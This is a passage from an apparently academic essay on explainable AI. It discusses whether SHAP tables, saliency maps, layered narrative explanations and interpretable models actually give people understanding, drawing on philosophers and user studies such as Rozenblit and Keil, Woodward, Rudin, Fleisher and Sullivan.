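where $H(Y)$ is the amount of information in $Y$ and $I(X;Y)$ is the part it shares with $X$. The overlap should be small but not zero, because people need something in common to connect the two explanations. The paper also assumes that each further piece of content adds less, since people tire. On this measure, a narrative that repeats a SHAP table gains almost nothing, and a counterfactual that tells a patient which change would alter the prediction gains a lot. But the formula counts information whether or not it is true. A narrative with an invented reason in it would score higher than an accurate one.

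### The feeling of understanding

In *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science*, Rozenblit and Keil (2002) showed that people can overestimate how well they understand things. Participants rated their understanding of everyday devices such as zips, flush toilets and cylinder locks, wrote step-by-step explanations of how some of them worked, and then rated themselves again. Their ratings fell, an effect Rozenblit and Keil called the illusion of explanatory depth. The illusion was much weaker for facts, procedures such as baking, and film plots. People who think they can bake a cake have usually tried, but they rarely have to explain how a lock works.

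They found the illusion strongest where people can see some of the parts at work. Someone looking at a zip may mistake what they can see for something they know. A heatmap can lead to the same mistake because it shows part of the explanation on top of the picture.

Chromik and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for the illusion in people without technical training who studied SHAP explanations of individual predictions. Participants became less confident in their understanding once the researchers examined it. According to the summary of the study in *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026), participants felt they understood the model but were poor at predicting its decisions in new cases.

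Trout (2002), in *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding*, had already argued that the feeling of understanding does not show that an explanation is good. He attributes the feeling largely to overconfidence bias, which makes people too sure of what they know, and hindsight bias, which makes an outcome seem to have been predictable all along. Readers are especially prone to hindsight bias when a prediction is explained, because they already know the prediction when the heatmap appears.

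The feeling of understanding could still be a rough guide if it tended to accompany real understanding. In Hase and Bansal's study, people rated each explanation and then used it to make a prediction. On film reviews, moving from a rating of 4 to 5 on the seven-point scale was associated with a change in accuracy of somewhere between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. A small positive link is possible, but people's ratings would be a poor substitute for testing their predictions.

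*Not All Explanations Are Sought* (2026) argues that people confuse feeling that they understand a system with being able to change what it does. For example, a refused loan applicant who reads a well-written explanation letter may wrongly believe that she knows how to get the loan next time.

### Answering what-if questions

Woodward (2003), in *Making Things Happen*, gives a standard that doesn't depend on the feeling of understanding. He argues that an explanation must help answer what-if-things-had-been-different questions by identifying factors that would change the outcome if someone intervened on them, and describing how it would change. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but pushing the needle down by hand won't cause one, so the barometer doesn't explain the storm.

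Prediction alone is therefore too weak a test of understanding. Someone who always answered "yes" in the experiment with cats and horses would predict the classifier better than most participants did, without knowing what would change its output. Better tests alter the input, as Hase and Bansal did in their counterfactual task.

Woodward's standard comes in degrees, so it suits layered explanations. In the hallway lamp example, only the second-order table shows that the two switches cancel each other out, so it supports more understanding than the single scores do. An accurate narrative of a SHAP table doesn't help someone who understands the table answer more questions, but an applicant who can't read the table may be unable to answer any without the narrative.

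Many philosophers think understanding takes more than correct answers. Anyone who can run the model can look up the answer to any what-if question, but nobody would call that understanding. De Regt and Dieks (2005), in *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding*, hold that people understand a theory when they can see roughly what follows from it without doing the exact calculation. For example, a physicist knows that a heated gas in a sealed tin will push harder on the lid before working out by how much. This view is a good reason to remove the explanation before testing people, as Colin and colleagues did, and to test them on new cases, since anyone who still answers correctly has learned something general.

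Some tests of "understanding" measure something else. *ConEx* (2026) asked 58 people to describe highlighted concepts in a word or two and measured how well their descriptions agreed. If everyone writes "pointed ears", the concept is easy to recognise, but the classifier's answer may not depend on it. *Conversational Explanations* (2025) asked people to choose the most accurate of three classifiers. All three gave the same answers to five images, so participants had only the explanations to go by. But the study used images selected so that the more accurate classifiers had more reasonable-looking explanations. Participants could do well by choosing the map that looked most sensible, a habit that misleads people when a plausible map is wrong.

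### Replacing the model

If people learn so little from explanations of opaque models, perhaps they should use different models. Rudin (2019) argues for this in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. An explanation that matched the model everywhere would be equivalent to the model, and nobody would need the original. So any explanation simpler than the model must be wrong somewhere. If it is wrong in one case out of ten and the user can't tell which, she can't rely on it in any particular case. For decisions about bail or medical treatment, Rudin would use a model that people can read directly.

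Her best-known example is a set of rules that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. The rules predict an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. They predict no arrest for everyone else. They are about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use.

A layered explanation looks even worse on this argument, because it can be wrong in more places. A letter explaining a loan decision may misreport the SHAP table, and the table may misrepresent the model. If the model consists of three readable rules, neither the letter nor the table is needed.

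The best reply to Rudin's dilemma is that an explanation doesn't have to copy the model. "The classifier stops recognising this horse when the tag is gone" is true, even though it describes only a tiny part of what the classifier does. The dilemma holds for explanations that imitate a model's answers, as a simple surrogate model does, but it has less force against a layer of explanation that makes a limited claim and tests it on the base model. A further layer can even reduce errors if it tests the explanation rather than restating it.

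Her recommendation also depends on a good readable model being available. She has argued convincingly that one often is for tables of meaningful features such as age and prior offences. Such models are much harder to find for photographs, and there is no readable substitute for a large language model.

Readable models don't guarantee understanding, either. Hase and Bansal tested a model that classifies each input by its similarity to stored examples (prototypes) and shows the closest one. It was only 0.3 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary network on film reviews and 1.6 points less on income data. With its explanations, people got 9.5 points better at predicting how changes to an input would affect its answer (p = 0.032), but no better at predicting its answers to new inputs. The model still uses a neural network to compute similarity, so Rudin might not count it as fully readable.

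Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, used models simple enough for anyone to work through by hand. People predicted a two-feature model's output better when they could see its weights. But seeing inside a model made people worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much to take in.

Where a simple model is equally accurate, Rudin's advice to use it is sound, and stacking explanations on a network wastes effort. But the advice doesn't help someone who has to explain a decision that an opaque model has already made.

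### Simplifications that help and simplifications that mislead

Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, questions whether an explanation that is wrong somewhere is therefore untrustworthy. Science often relies on useful but false assumptions. The ideal gas law, for example, treats molecules as points that don't attract one another, which is false of every real gas. It still helps us understand how pressure depends on temperature, because in a thin gas the size of the molecules and the forces between them make little difference. Fleisher argues that methods such as LIME work in the same way, because a straight-line approximation leaves out whatever matters little near the input.

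Each added layer of explanation simplifies further. A narrative leaves out most of the features, and researchers who trace circuits in a language model merge dozens of features into one group. If Fleisher is right, simplifying is not a fault in itself. Knowing every feature of a network does not amount to understanding the network, just as knowing every molecule in a tin does not amount to understanding what the tin holds.

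But physicists know what the gas law leaves out and roughly at what density it fails. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, also compare explanation methods with scientific models, but draw a more cautious conclusion. They see a simplified model as a do-it-yourself kit for explanations, useful to a trained person who knows its limits and can use it to answer what-if questions. They consider it less suitable as a finished explanation for a layperson. They point out that people usually want an answer to a narrower question, such as why the bank refused this loan when it approved that one.

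The loan applicant's case shows how a second layer of explanation can make a good simplification misleading. Suppose her predicted risk rises by one percentage point for every month of the loan up to 36 months, and then stays level. At 48 months, a straight-line approximation gives the length of the loan a slope of zero. This is a good idealisation, because it is exactly right for any change of up to 12 months. A language model then writes, "The length of your loan made no difference." The zero is reported correctly, but the sentence leaves out the range, so a reader will take it to cover an 18-month loan, which would lower her risk by 18 points.

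Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, develops a framework for distinguishing idealizations from deceptive explanations. She agrees with Fleisher that an explanation isn't flawed simply because it contains falsehoods, but she wants researchers to evaluate each distortion as scientists do, by checking what purpose it serves and whether it interferes with that purpose. She finds that the leading feature-importance methods and counterfactual explanations currently fall short of this standard, and suggests ways to repair them.

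This position is stronger, or at least puts the burden of proof in the right place. Fleisher shows that a simplified explanation can give understanding, but whether a particular one does depends on whether someone has measured where it fails. Adding another layer of explanation is justified only if it keeps that information or adds to it.

### Understanding the model and understanding the world

A doctor may care more about understanding a disease than about understanding the model that detects it. Sullivan (2022) argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that an opaque model can help people understand a phenomenon in the world. The main obstacle is usually what she calls link uncertainty, a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon, rather than opacity. Decades of medical research tie the look of a mole to skin cancer, so there is good evidence linking a network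 that recognises melanomas from photographs to the disease. Another network guesses people's sexual orientation from their faces, but there is little independent evidence for the biological explanation its makers proposed, so a clearer view of its weights would not teach anyone more about sexual orientation.

A layered explanation links the narrative to the saliency map, the map to the model, and the model to the world. Evidence for one link does not support the others. The loan letter that attributed a refusal to a "limited financial cushion" moved from a claim about the model to a claim about the world without evidence for either. By contrast, when an analysis using Integrated Hessians indicated that two leukaemia drugs worked against each other, the researchers checked the finding against external data. This supported the link between the model and the world, which further analysis of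 the network could not have done.

Räz and Beisbart (2022), in *The Importance of Understanding Deep Learning*, object that Sullivan gives too small a role to understanding the model. They accept that a poorly understood network can give some weak understanding of a phenomenon, but deny that it can explain the phenomenon. The horse classifier that relied on a photographer's tag illustrates their point. It was about as accurate as its rival, and there is plenty of evidence that horses look different from cars, so its link to horses seemed good from the outside. The researchers discovered the problem only by finding out what the classifier responded to.

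Sullivan can accept much of this, since she requires people to know in broad terms how a model works, and knowing that it relies on a tag meets that requirement. Part of her argument survives, because explanations of the model are only part of the evidence for its link to the world. They can expose a bad link, as the maps of horses did, but they can't establish a good one by themselves.

### Explanations that nobody has explained

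Peter Lipton argues in *Inference to the Best Explanation* (2004) that an explanation can provide understanding without itself being understood. A drought can explain a poor harvest even if nobody knows why there was a drought, and a headache can explain why a friend missed a party, whatever caused the headache. Any explanation can prompt another "why?", so if each one had to be understood first, a second explanation of a map would need a third, and nobody would understand anything until the series ended.

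If that is right, a saliency map doesn't need a further explanation just because nobody has explained it. "The classifier reacted to the tag" explains why it labeled a sports car a horse, even if we don't know how the tag came to matter during training.

But Lipton's drought explains something only if it happened. People who doubt a saliency map usually want to know whether the tag really mattered, so they are asking for evidence, not for an explanation of an accepted fact. Lipton's argument therefore counts against layers that only explain why the map looks as it does, but not against testing the map.

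It also matters whether the answer to a further "why" is about the model or the attribution method. Suppose someone asks why a map gives the word "bad" a positive score in "this movie was not bad". One answer is that "not" reverses the effect of "bad" in the network, which is new information about the model. Another is that a different baseline would have given a different score. This is about the method and explains nothing about the network, though it may stop a reader from taking the score too seriously.

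A series of explanations can stop before every question is answered. Drought is enough to explain why a farmer's harvest failed this year, but a farmer deciding whether to dig a well also needs to know whether droughts will become more common. Similarly, a loan applicant considering a shorter loan needs the model to be run again for that loan rather than a further explanation of the first result.
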